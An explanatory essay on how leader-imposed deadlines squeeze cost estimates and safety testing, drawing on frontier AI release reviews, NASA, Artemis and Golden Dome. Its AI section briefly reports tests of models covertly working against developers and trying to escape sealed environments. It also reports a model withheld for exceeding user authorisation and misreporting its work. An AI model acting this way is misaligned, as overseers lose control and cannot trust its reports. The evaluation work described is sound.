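# Executive-set deadlines and the safety review of frontier AI releases

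## Deadlines, estimates and the path of an AI model to release

In mid-November 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours that its rival Anthropic was building a chatbot, and told staff to have their own ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*.

Altman's two weeks were an executive-set deadline, a completion date that a political or company leader chooses for reasons outside the technical work, with a penalty for missing it. Presidents and ministers set such dates for spacecraft, reactors and vaccines, and chief executives set them for products. They often do so before anyone knows whether engineers can finish the work safely in time. This is unusually hard to determine for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, because neither testing before release nor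 experience afterward clearly shows whether a model is safe.

### What counts as an executive-set deadline

The core of the definition comes from political science. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 study of drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, defines a deadline as a target time for a decision or task combined with an explicit or implicit penalty for missing it. Without a penalty, it is only a target date. The accounts of ChatGPT's launch mention no formal penalty, but employees usually face an implicit one when their chief executive tells them to hurry.

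The effect of a deadline depends on how long the work would have taken without it, so even a deadline with a penalty may change nothing. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes on a term paper before grading it. Professors who already took 15 minutes will carry on as before. Those who used to take an hour will have to leave something out, and their students may get less feedback.

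The study concerns deadlines that Congress sets for an agency, and its definition of a deadline leaves out who picked the date and why. Both matter for a launch date. When an engineering team sets its own deadline after going through the remaining work, the date reflects the team's judgement of that work, whereas an executive-set date reflects a leader's judgement of something else, such as an election, a share offering or a competitor's plans.

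People often confuse deadlines with estimates. An estimate is a forecast of when the work will finish or what it will cost, and a proper one gives a range with probabilities, such as a 50% chance of finishing by March and a 90% chance by August. An estimate should change when new information arrives, but a deadline changes only when the person who set it agrees. The confusion usually starts when a manager asks for an estimate, is told "March", and passes that date on as a commitment.

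A promise to a customer commits the company to someone outside it, who may well accept a delay in return for a better product. The promise becomes an executive-set deadline when a leader makes it to win the sale and then holds the engineers to it.

Other time limits apply to reviewers. A maximum review window caps how long they may take. The FDA, for example, has six months for "priority" drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. This is a deadline by the 2012 definition, but the reviewers can meet it by turning the drug down. A company can meet an executive-set launch date only by launching, so that date fixes the outcome of the review as well as its timing. A minimum waiting period requires a set time to pass before the next step may begin. It protects the reviewers' time but does not oblige anyone to spend that time checking.

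Some dates are harder to classify. Spacecraft can leave for Mars on an efficient path only during a few weeks about every 26 months. Missing the window is expensive, but nobody chose it and no minister can move it, so it is not an executive-set deadline. Choosing to fly in this window rather than the next can create one, if a leader makes that choice for reasons of prestige or budget. The calendar fixes the date of a national anniversary, but a politician decides that a machine must be running by then, as the US government did when it set a deadline of 4 July 2026 for test reactors.

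Statutory deadlines fit the definition loosely at best, because a legislature sets them and only a legislature can change them. In 1988, for example, Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency ten years to re-register 700 pesticide substances. Evidence about statutory deadlines is still useful because the officials who have to meet them feel much the same pressure.

A launch that a company brings forward because a rival is about to launch is an executive-set deadline if a leader moved the date on that account. The trouble is showing that someone did. ChatGPT is a fairly clear case: OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, and the rumours about Anthropic pulled the date forward by about four months. (Anthropic did not launch its own chatbot, Claude, until a few months after ChatGPT.)

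The case of GPT-5.2 is much less clear. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to concentrate staff and computing power on ChatGPT, and 9to5Mac relayed a report from The Verge that OpenAI would release GPT-5.2 sooner than expected in response. When the model came out on 11 December, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped but was not the reason for releasing it that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, pointed out that customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished it before the code red. These accounts could both be true, since OpenAI could have released a finished model earlier than it had intended. Similar release dates alone are even weaker evidence of a changed schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI released new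 models within hours of each other on 22 September 2026, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* reported, but an outsider cannot tell from the timing whether either company had changed its plans.

### Government executives and company executives

"Executive" covers both heads of government, with their ministers, and the people who run companies. The two groups can impose different penalties for missing a deadline. A government can withhold contracts and money or change the rules. An AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), formerly the US Department of Defense, issued on 9 January 2026 sets a rolling deadline for vendors, who must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy as making this "a primary procurement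 criterion", so a vendor that cannot keep up risks losing the sale.

The same strategy puts pressure on the department's own staff. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, officials will review the resources of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive non-statutory requirements, including those on testing and evaluation. The department has to fit its checks into the 30 days after the vendor releases the model, so the vendor chooses when that period starts. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, a later national security directive instructs agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, but this penalty is not tied to a date.

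Governments can also delay releases. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request and announced its public launch in July, after further testing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes*.

A chief executive can penalize staff more directly, through budgets, staffing, promotion and dismissal. In 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, clashed with Altman over whether the company could meet the requirements for a stock market listing on a compressed timetable. The Indian Express reported that Altman told Friar to figure it out or hire different bankers and lawyers who could. OpenAI later postponed the listing until 2027. Investors and customers can also punish the company as a whole. Some investors began to reassess Anthropic's position when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sold well in September 2026. Anthropic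 was then considering whether to release a new model before its own listing, and was assessing the model's safety as part of the same discussions, according to Mint's *Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO*.

Carpenter and colleagues observe that anyone can see a missed deadline and that punishment follows quickly, while the harms of a poor decision are uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear, if they appear at all. Whoever sets the deadline, this difference creates schedule pressure, an incentive to change how people do the work, or how they judge it, to meet the date. For example, The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives told employees worried about monitoring that tests had to move fast for models to ship on time.

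### From training to release

AI companies release models in different ways, but their safety policies have much in common. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment among the shared features. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's process into research, in which staff train and test a model in a sealed-off computing environment; internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment to everyone else. A model needs a safety review to move from each stage to the next, which includes testing the model, judging the results and deciding whether to proceed.

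Each of those transitions is a release gate, a decision point that a system may pass only if stated conditions hold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the principle in 2023. A company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each, and is prepared to pause if the protections are not in place. A gate of this kind has no set date. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, when OpenAI tightened its requirements for training runs in August 2026, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there" if their runs did not meet them.

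**Training** comes first. Researchers and engineers choose the data and methods, then run the training on large clusters of chips. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Computing power is the main constraint, but people's time is also needed when someone has to decide whether a run may continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

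During training, engineers save **checkpoints**, which are copies of the model in its current state. Saving one takes few resources and lets testing start before training ends. OpenAI gives early checkpoints to outside testers, and for GPT-4o it used weaknesses that red teamers found in earlier checkpoints to build tests for later ones (OpenAI, 2024). Starting early saves calendar time, but testers may be working on a version that the public never gets.

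**Evaluations** are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Company staff run most of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* distinguishes "scalable" evaluations from slower evidence such as expert consultations and resource-intensive tests by third parties. Rerunning a scalable evaluation mostly takes computing power, while the slower kind of evidence takes people weeks to produce. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review its methods because few of them could have repeated the experiments. The review led to changes in the tests, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as a multi-week process.

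Longer assessments are now under way. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. One, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the responsible engineers, depending on the evaluation. Additional computing power would not reduce the time needed for the conversations with engineers.

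Review depth is how much independent checking a reviewer does before deciding, and a span of four months does not measure it. A reviewer who spent all four months on the developer's own summaries could go less deep than one who had two weeks with the raw results. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement but objected to its depth because the access falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged.

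**Red teaming** is a deliberate search for harmful or unintended behaviour, by people or by other models. More than 70 outside experts red-teamed GPT-4o. Recruiting and briefing experts takes calendar time, as does waiting for them to find problems. Models can do part of the work with computing power instead. At OpenAI, teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape the sealed environments they are trained in.

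Engineers then build **safeguards** against the risks found in testing. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use or restrict who can reach it. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 flag a request as risky, an older and weaker model handles it instead. Stronger models need more of this work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Release therefore required stronger safeguards. Designing them takes skilled people, and each change requires more testing, so in practice the steps overlap and repeat.

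The next step is the **written safety report**. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two that the company's staff produce for internal use. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the protections and how staff verified that they work. The company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. People do most of the work of writing and reading these documents.

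An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and makes a recommendation. Company leaders then decide whether to release the model, and the board oversees them. So the people who judge whether the model is ready either chose the release date or answer to those who did.

Safety concerns can still stop a release when there is pressure to meet a date. In late September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on keeping to what users had authorised and on how it told them about its work. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that the announcement came just before the company's developer day. A new model would have been welcome then, but missing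 a developer day carries a milder penalty than defying a chief executive's order to ship.

A model that passes may still go out by **staged release**, first to a few users and then to more, with a decision between the stages. The term goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI (2024) recalls that it released a family of models gradually, to give people time to assess each stage, and published the full model after observing no significant misuse. Companies now more often release a single model to successively larger groups of users. GPT-5.2 went to selected business customers first, and Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. Staff choose the early users and watch what happens. The stages are meant to take time because problems appear only as people use the model. Staging also lets a leader who has announced a date open the model to a small group on that day and decide about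 everyone else later.

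## What a fixed date does to cost and schedule estimates

An announced completion date is one point in the range of dates that engineers estimate. How realistic it is depends on the estimated probability of finishing by then.

Suppose the engineers' median estimate for their project is 36 months, meaning they think it is as likely to take more time as less. Projects can run late by much more than they can finish early, so the distribution should have a longer tail on the late side. Estimators often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 0.3, about two-thirds of the outcomes lie between 27 and 49 months.

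The natural logarithm of 24/36 is −0.405, and dividing it by 0.3 gives −1.35, so 24 months lies 1.35 standard deviations below the median and the chance of finishing by then is about 9%. For a 70% chance the project needs 36 × e^(0.3 × 0.524), or about 42 months, and for a 90% chance it needs about 53. If a minister promises the result in 24 months, the chance stays at about 9% until somebody changes the work, for example by dropping features or hiring more people.

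Most large projects also consist of several pieces of work that must all finish. Take three teams that work independently, each with an 80% chance of being on time. The chance that all three will be on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Each team leader can honestly report that things look good while the project as a whole is close to a coin toss. (Real teams are rarely independent. A funding gap can delay all of them at once, and shared causes like that push the joint figure up, though never above 80%.)

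### NASA's joint confidence level

NASA calculates a joint cost and schedule confidence level, which NASA (2012) defines as the probability that a project will cost no more than its target and also finish by its target date. Analysts list the project's tasks, the order in which they must happen, and a range of durations and costs for each task. They add risks, such as a failed engine test, with a probability and a consequence. A computer then simulates the project many times, drawing different durations, costs and mishaps on each run, and plots every run as a dot on a chart of cost against finishing date. Wilson and Stelly explain in *NASA JCL* that the joint confidence for any date and cost is the share of dots that fall on or before that date and at or below that cost.

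NASA's policy is to budget projects at a 70% confidence level. *Impact of Confidence Levels* (Bitten, 2017) describes this as a response to overruns that occurred when budgets were based mainly on a project's first estimate.

Analysts who work in this order reach the date last. When the date is imposed, they start with it and have to find inputs that lead to it. In the example above, a 70% chance of finishing in 24 months would require a median of about 20.5 months instead of 36, so someone has to take more than 15 months out of the plan. The project can shorten the work itself by building less or paying for extra shifts. An analyst can also change only the model, by assuming shorter repairs, omitting a risk or supposing that every test succeeds the first time. Anyone who sees only the final "70%" cannot tell which of these happened. If only the model changed, the work still runs late, and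 testing loses time because it comes last.

Analysts may not notice that they are doing this. Prince (2017) recalls in *Being Certain about Uncertainty* that NASA staff could handle the mathematics of cost risk but had no standard for judging whether their confidence levels were any good.

The 70% figures can be checked against the record of finished projects. If they are right, about three projects in ten should miss their cost or their date. Prince (2024) reports in *Psychology of Cost Estimating* that 84% of 156 NASA projects had some cost growth and that almost 30% grew by half or more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found better results more recently, with most major projects that completed development since 2009 avoiding significant overruns, although three of the 53 it analysed accounted for almost half of the total. NASA sets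 its baselines only after the preliminary design, so this record leaves out any earlier growth.

### Three reasons why estimates come out low

People underestimate how long their own tasks will take even when they have no deadline. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979, describing how planners imagine how the job will go and neglect how similar jobs went. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but they took 55. Even their forecasts assuming everything went badly averaged only 49 days.

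Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has already heard. Aranda and Easterbrook tested it on software estimates in 2005. All participants read the same project description, but some also read a guess of two months from a manager who admitted to knowing little about software, and others read a guess of 20 months. Participants who saw the 20-month guess gave estimates about twice as long as those who saw no guess, and those who saw the two-month guess gave the shortest estimates. An announced launch date is a much stronger anchor than that manager's guess because it comes from someone who controls the budget.

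A sponsor who wants a project approved has an incentive to deliberately give a low cost and an early date, expecting that nobody will cancel the project once it is half built. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg made the best-known case for this explanation with Holm and Buhl in 2002. They found that costs had exceeded the forecast in almost nine out of ten of 258 transport projects, and that the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. They argued that honest errors should fall both above and below the actual cost and shrink as forecasters learn, but they saw no improvement over 70 years.

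That pattern is weaker evidence of lying than it appears. The planning fallacy also produces errors in one direction, and experience does little to reduce it. Eliasson and Fosgerau pointed out in 2013 that selection can produce them too. If governments approve the projects that look cheapest, they will mostly approve those whose costs someone happened to underestimate, even when every forecaster is honest.

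Other evidence can better distinguish deliberate understatement, anchoring and the planning fallacy. Interviews can reveal deliberate understatement, as can private documents that contain a higher figure than the one the sponsor published. Martin Wachs, who studied American transit planning in the 1980s, spoke to forecasters whose superiors had made them revise their numbers until the project looked worthwhile. Anchoring would move estimates toward an announced date, whether it was early or late, even among people with nothing to gain. Where estimators lose money by being wrong, deliberate understatement should fade but the planning fallacy should persist.

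Low first estimates at NASA seem to have more than one cause. In a report reproduced by SpaceRef, NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), urged the agency's leaders to temper a "culture of optimism". The OIG also described a "too big to fail" mentality about the largest missions, which gives their sponsors little reason to fear the consequences of a low estimate.

### Apollo

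In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. People usually cite this case to defend an ambitious deadline, but it is an odd example because NASA's leaders had already made both the cost estimate and the date more cautious.

Historians usually say that NASA's engineers put the cost at $10 billion to $12 billion and that the agency's administrator, James Webb, raised the figure to $20 billion before passing it on. An early draft of Kennedy's speech also named 1967 as the year of the landing, and Webb got the wording loosened. The change mattered because a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, and NASA did not fly a crew until October 1968. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline and well after the date in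 the draft.

NASA later reported a total cost of $25.4 billion, including the five landings that followed the first. This is 27% above Webb's figure and more than double the engineers'. Wilson and Stelly list Apollo's cost growth as 64%, which would fit a starting estimate of about $15 billion. The size of Apollo's overrun depends largely on which early estimate is used as the baseline.

Generous funding was also a major reason Apollo met its deadline. NASA received more than 4% of federal spending in 1966, so its managers could pay to develop several systems at once and test them heavily. Because Kennedy fixed the date but Congress let the cost rise, Apollo is weak evidence about projects in which a leader fixes both the date and the cost.

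### The Moon landing planned for 2024

In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence directed NASA to land astronauts on the Moon within five years. The agency had been planning for 2028. Pence said that if NASA could not meet the deadline, the organisation would have to change, not the mission. The programme, soon named Artemis, has had several target dates since.

| When NASA or the White House gave the target | First crewed landing |
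|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | 2028 |
| March 2019 | 2024 |
| November 2021 | 2025 |
| January 2024 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | mid-2027 |
| October 2026 | 2028 |

Seven years after Pence spoke, NASA is aiming for the same year it had in mind before. The 2024 deadline may still have helped, since a programme without one might have slipped into the 2030s. The deadline also did not cause all the trouble, because the Artemis rocket and its crew capsule, Orion, were already late when it was set. They were originally due to fly together as early as 2017, according to The Verge Today's *Nasa artemis moon landing 2026 office inspector general report* (2021). That article also reported the inspector general's forecasts that a landing would happen in 2026 at the earliest and that spending on Artemis would reach $93 billion.

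The lander provides the clearest comparison between a target and an estimate. A NASA review in December 2023 found a 70% chance that SpaceX's Starship would be ready for a landing by February 2028, SpaceNews reported. A month later NASA announced a landing in September 2026, 17 months before that date. NASA's rules allow managers to aim for an earlier date than the one they formally commit to, with time and money held in reserve, and doing so can be sensible. But if the lander's schedule had the same spread as the worked example, the chance of having it ready by September 2026 was about one in five.

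By July 2026 SpaceX was more than a year behind its original schedule for key events, including the uncrewed landing test, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual assessment of the agency's major projects. NASA was reviewing both the February 2028 date and the lander's $4.9 billion cost baseline. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* put the increases in contract prices at only 6% for SpaceX and less than 1% for Blue Origin, the other lander company. These are fixed-price contracts, under which the companies absorb most overruns, so NASA's payments do not show the full cost of the work.

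Costs elsewhere in the programme grew much more. According to GAO, Orion finished development three years late and about $3.5 billion over a baseline of $6.8 billion. The contract for a new launch tower rose from $383 million in 2019 to more than $1.1 billion before NASA stopped work on it.

That was part of a larger change of plan in February and March 2026. NASA also dropped a more powerful upper stage for the rocket and paused Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit. Contracts for the abandoned hardware had reached $5.9 billion, according to *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*. NASA moved the landing from Artemis III to Artemis IV and made Artemis III a docking test in Earth orbit.

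The new plan keeps both landers in contention, and NASA intends to choose between them as late as possible, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. Developing two landers in parallel improves NASA's chances because only one has to be ready. If each independently had a 50% chance of being ready, the chance of having at least one would be 75%. The docking test is harder to arrange because it needs three different rockets to launch in quick succession. Sauers (2026), in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, reported in September that this test was already about three months behind. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, described a launch in summer 2027 as the best case.

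The cost added by the changing dates is unknown. In a 2026 letter, GAO noted that NASA had not taken steps to create a life-cycle cost estimate for the Artemis III mission.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a planned shield against missile attacks on the United States. In 2025 President Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to WMUK's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

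The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, published *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* in May 2026. It estimates that developing, deploying and running such a system for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. That is almost seven times the president's price, but the two figures do not cover the same thing. The Pentagon had not disclosed what it planned to build, so CBO priced a hypothetical system with the capabilities that Trump's executive order called for. About 60% of the total pays for interceptors in space. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, they cost so much because the system would need 7,800 satellites in low orbits, and the government would have to replace each one every five years.

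A fairer comparison excludes operating costs, but the CBO still puts acquisition alone at just over $1 trillion, against the Pentagon's current figure of $185 billion to deploy Golden Dome over the next decade. The CBO concluded that the Pentagon must be planning a more limited system, expecting money from other budgets, or both, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026).

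General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, objects that the CBO extrapolated from the cost of old technology that Golden Dome will not use. He may be right about some components, but outsiders have had little chance to check, because the programme first briefed the CBO only five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*).

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has scaled back what it promises. MeriTalk's *Sen King* reported that Guetlein now expects completion by 2035, seven years later than first planned. Only a first stage is still due in 2028, which connects and upgrades existing weapons to deter a limited attack or a strike on the country's leaders. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* calls this a much smaller job than the one in the executive order. Guetlein has also told Congress that the Pentagon will not pursue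 the space interceptors if they prove unaffordable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*.

So the Pentagon could meet the 2028 date and stay near the original price without building what the president described. Without the internal estimates, we cannot tell whether the first figures came from optimism, anchoring on the end of a presidential term, or salesmanship.

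### The case for underestimating

The economist Albert Hirschman thought a low estimate could be useful. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), a study of 11 projects financed by the World Bank, he argued that people underestimate their own ingenuity, so they would turn down many manageable tasks if they saw the difficulties in advance. In his account, a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties until people are committed and have to find solutions. One example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, built to use local bamboo. Soon after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found supplies elsewhere in the country and began research into faster-growing plants, and the mill ended up with a more varied supply than its planners had imagined.

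Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in 2016 with a much larger sample of 2,062 projects. If Hirschman was right, unexpected benefits should usually outweigh unexpected costs, but this was true of only about a fifth of the projects. More often, planners had underestimated costs and overestimated benefits, a pattern Flyvbjerg and Sunstein called the malevolent hiding hand. Flyvbjerg has also argued that when money is limited, projects with low cost estimates get funded ahead of better projects whose sponsors were more honest.

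Lavagnon Ika and other critics have faulted the test for comparing results with forecasts, since a project can fall short of an inflated forecast and still be well worth its cost. The test also doesn't account for the good projects that accurate estimates would have stopped. I don't expect either objection to make Hirschman's argument hold for most projects, though both allow for exceptions.

A fixed date makes the argument harder to apply. The paper mill's managers could take the time they needed to find new supplies, but a team that discovers an unexpected difficulty six months before a fixed launch date has to solve it in that time, deliver less, or accept more risk.

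### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting is the usual remedy for optimistic estimates. A forecaster picks a group of similar finished projects, the reference class, and works out the distribution of their overruns. The forecaster then adjusts the new estimate according to how much risk of an overrun the sponsor will accept. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated these adjustments for the British Department for Transport. A rail project needed 40% added to its initial estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget. For an 80% chance it needed 57%, so a railway estimated at £1 billion should have had a budget of £1.57 billion. The method does not use the announced date, and it corrects for the planning fallacy and deliberate understatement without anyone having to prove which was at work.

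NASA's inspector general applied the same reasoning to the Artemis spacesuits. Recent NASA spaceflight programmes took 8.7 years on average from contract to test flight, and the original suit schedules allowed less than half of that. If the manufacturer, Axiom, takes the average time, the suits will be ready in 2031, three years after the planned landing, according to Ex Terra's *NASA OIG*. Axiom was still working toward a demonstration in late 2027. Axiom could be faster than average, but anyone who expects it to be twice as fast as its predecessors should have a reason.

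The method has far fewer past projects to draw on when a milestone is new. Only Apollo has landed people on the Moon, first in 1969. SpaceX's lander depends on moving very cold propellant between Starships in orbit, which GAO lists among the programme's top risks. No set of completed projects shows how long that takes to develop. Forecasters can widen the class to "large space projects", but then they must decide which are similar enough, and sponsors and critics will pick different ones.

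This problem is acute for Golden Dome. Its closest predecessor, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, ended after 10 years and $30 billion without a working shield, as Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) recounts. That program has no completion date to include in an average, and a forecaster who leaves out cancelled projects will underestimate how long such projects take. Guetlein denies that old systems are any guide.

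Forecasters can still split a new project into parts, use past records to estimate the familiar parts, and give wide ranges for the rest. They at least know what would count as finishing a new kind of rocket, but some AI milestones have no agreed test of completion, so even a long list of earlier attempts would contain no completion dates to average.

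## Why testing time is cut when a project runs late

When a project takes longer than estimated and the deadline stays fixed, the team has to cut time from the remaining work. Much of that work is testing, because the team can test a complete system only after building it.

Suppose a 52-week plan allows 42 weeks for building and 10 for testing. If building takes 8 weeks (19%) longer than planned, only two weeks remain for testing, so a fairly ordinary delay has removed 80% of the test time. If 42 weeks is the median estimate and the spread is the same as in the earlier lognormal example, there is a 28% chance that building will run at least 8 weeks late and a 24% chance that it will take all 52 weeks or more, leaving no time for testing.

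Late projects may also need more testing than those on schedule, since whatever delayed development often leaves faults in the software. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, a 2019 review of 102 papers by Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, cites an observation by Ebert and Jones that programs with too many defects get stuck in testing because they don't work. Testers have to send such a program back, wait for repairs and repeat earlier tests in case the repairs broke something else. Extra staff may not help much. The software engineer Frederick Brooks warned in the 1970s that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the newcomers have to learn the work from colleagues who are already behind.

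### Ways to keep the date

The simplest way to make up time is to run fewer tests. A hurried team will probably keep the tests of normal use and drop those of rare conditions or heavy loads. An outsider would have to compare the original test plan with the results to notice, and companies rarely publish both. Testers can also start on an unfinished version. They may find some problems early, but their results may not hold for the finished product, and outsiders cannot tell which version they tested unless the developer discloses it.

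A manager can accept a known fault or an untested part by signing a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed with a system that does not meet a requirement. Investigators can later use the signature to establish who accepted the risk, but the public seldom sees it before launch. Reducing what the team delivers is more visible because customers notice when a promised feature is missing. It is also the only one of these responses that leaves less to test.

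Concurrency means building and testing a system at the same time, and sometimes putting it into service too. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the military to begin fielding defences against long-range missiles by 2004. The Missile Defense Agency put its first interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004, while it was still developing the system. In the next two flight tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the test interceptor failed to leave its silo. Officials argued that a partly tested defence was better than none.

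The agency later installed a newer interceptor model before it had hit a target in a test, and the model failed both of its tests in 2010. GAO found that the cost of proving the design and repairing the interceptors already delivered had risen from $236 million to more than $1 billion. Outsiders could follow this because the agency announced its deliveries and major flight tests, but they could not have followed the same events at a company that works on its product in private.

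### Austin's model of hidden shortcuts

Developers can also save time without telling their managers. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School described a team that was late with software for a new factory, according to INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001). The developers took a shortcut that they knew would crash the system later, when their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

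Austin modelled how developers decide whether to take shortcuts under deadline pressure in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as a game between two developers who report to the same manager. Each has the same probability of getting an unrealistic deadline, and neither knows whether the other has one. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can either admit to being late or take a shortcut that the manager cannot detect.

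A developer who admits to being late suffers a career penalty, C, but only if the other developer appears to be on time. Shortcuts damage the company's reputation, and each developer loses Q₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and Q₂ if both do. In the model, C > Q₂ > Q₁ > 0, so a developer loses more by being the only one to admit lateness than from the damage to the company's reputation when both take shortcuts.

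Suppose one developer expects the other to be honest. The other will then appear on time only if its deadline is realistic, which happens with probability 1 − p. Admitting to being late therefore carries an average loss of (1 − p)C, while a shortcut carries a loss of Q₁. Honesty leads to the smaller loss when (1 − p)C is less than Q₁, that is, when p is greater than 1 − Q₁/C.

If C is 4 and Q₁ is 2, that threshold is 0.5. When 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, the penalty for honesty is 2.4 and the penalty for a shortcut is 2, so both developers take shortcuts whenever they are late. When 90% are unrealistic, the penalty for honesty is only 0.4, so neither does. In the model, tighter deadlines therefore lead to more shortcuts up to the threshold and to none beyond it, where so many developers miss deadlines that there is little shame in it. Austin advised managers to plan with padded estimates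 but give developers deliberately short deadlines, which they would regularly miss.

This works only if the developers trust each other. A developer who takes shortcuts always appears to be on time, so one who expects the other to take them faces the full penalty C for being honest. Both may therefore keep taking shortcuts even above the threshold.

The advice also suits executive-set deadlines poorly. A president's launch date is public and occurs only once, and missing it is far from routine. In the model, raising the penalty C from 4 to 20 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes it harder for aggressive deadlines to produce honesty.

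Basten and colleagues ran the first experiments on the model, using students at a German university who had nearly finished a software course. In one experiment, 48 students chose between being honest and taking shortcuts for small sums of money, with the same penalties as above. They took shortcuts to meet 75% of the unrealistic deadlines when 40% of all deadlines were unrealistic, and 21% when 90% were.

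In the other experiment, 124 students also did short programming tasks, and the share of unrealistic deadlines on which they took shortcuts fell only from 58% in the first group to 40% in the second. The second group faced unrealistic deadlines twice as often, so it took more shortcuts in total, 127 compared with 92 over the same number of tasks. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure can help quality. But a customer cares about the total number of shortcuts, which rose in this experiment, the closer of the two to real work.

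### Evidence from software projects

Studies of companies find that some pressure can help. Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, examined 66 projects. They measured schedule pressure as the share of the estimated time that the customer negotiated away, so cutting a ten-month estimate to eight months would count as 20%. As budget pressure rose, projects at first took less time and effort, but beyond a certain point they took more. Greater schedule pressure was associated with shorter projects and less effort across its whole range. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, also found a turning point for time pressure, and no significant effect on quality.

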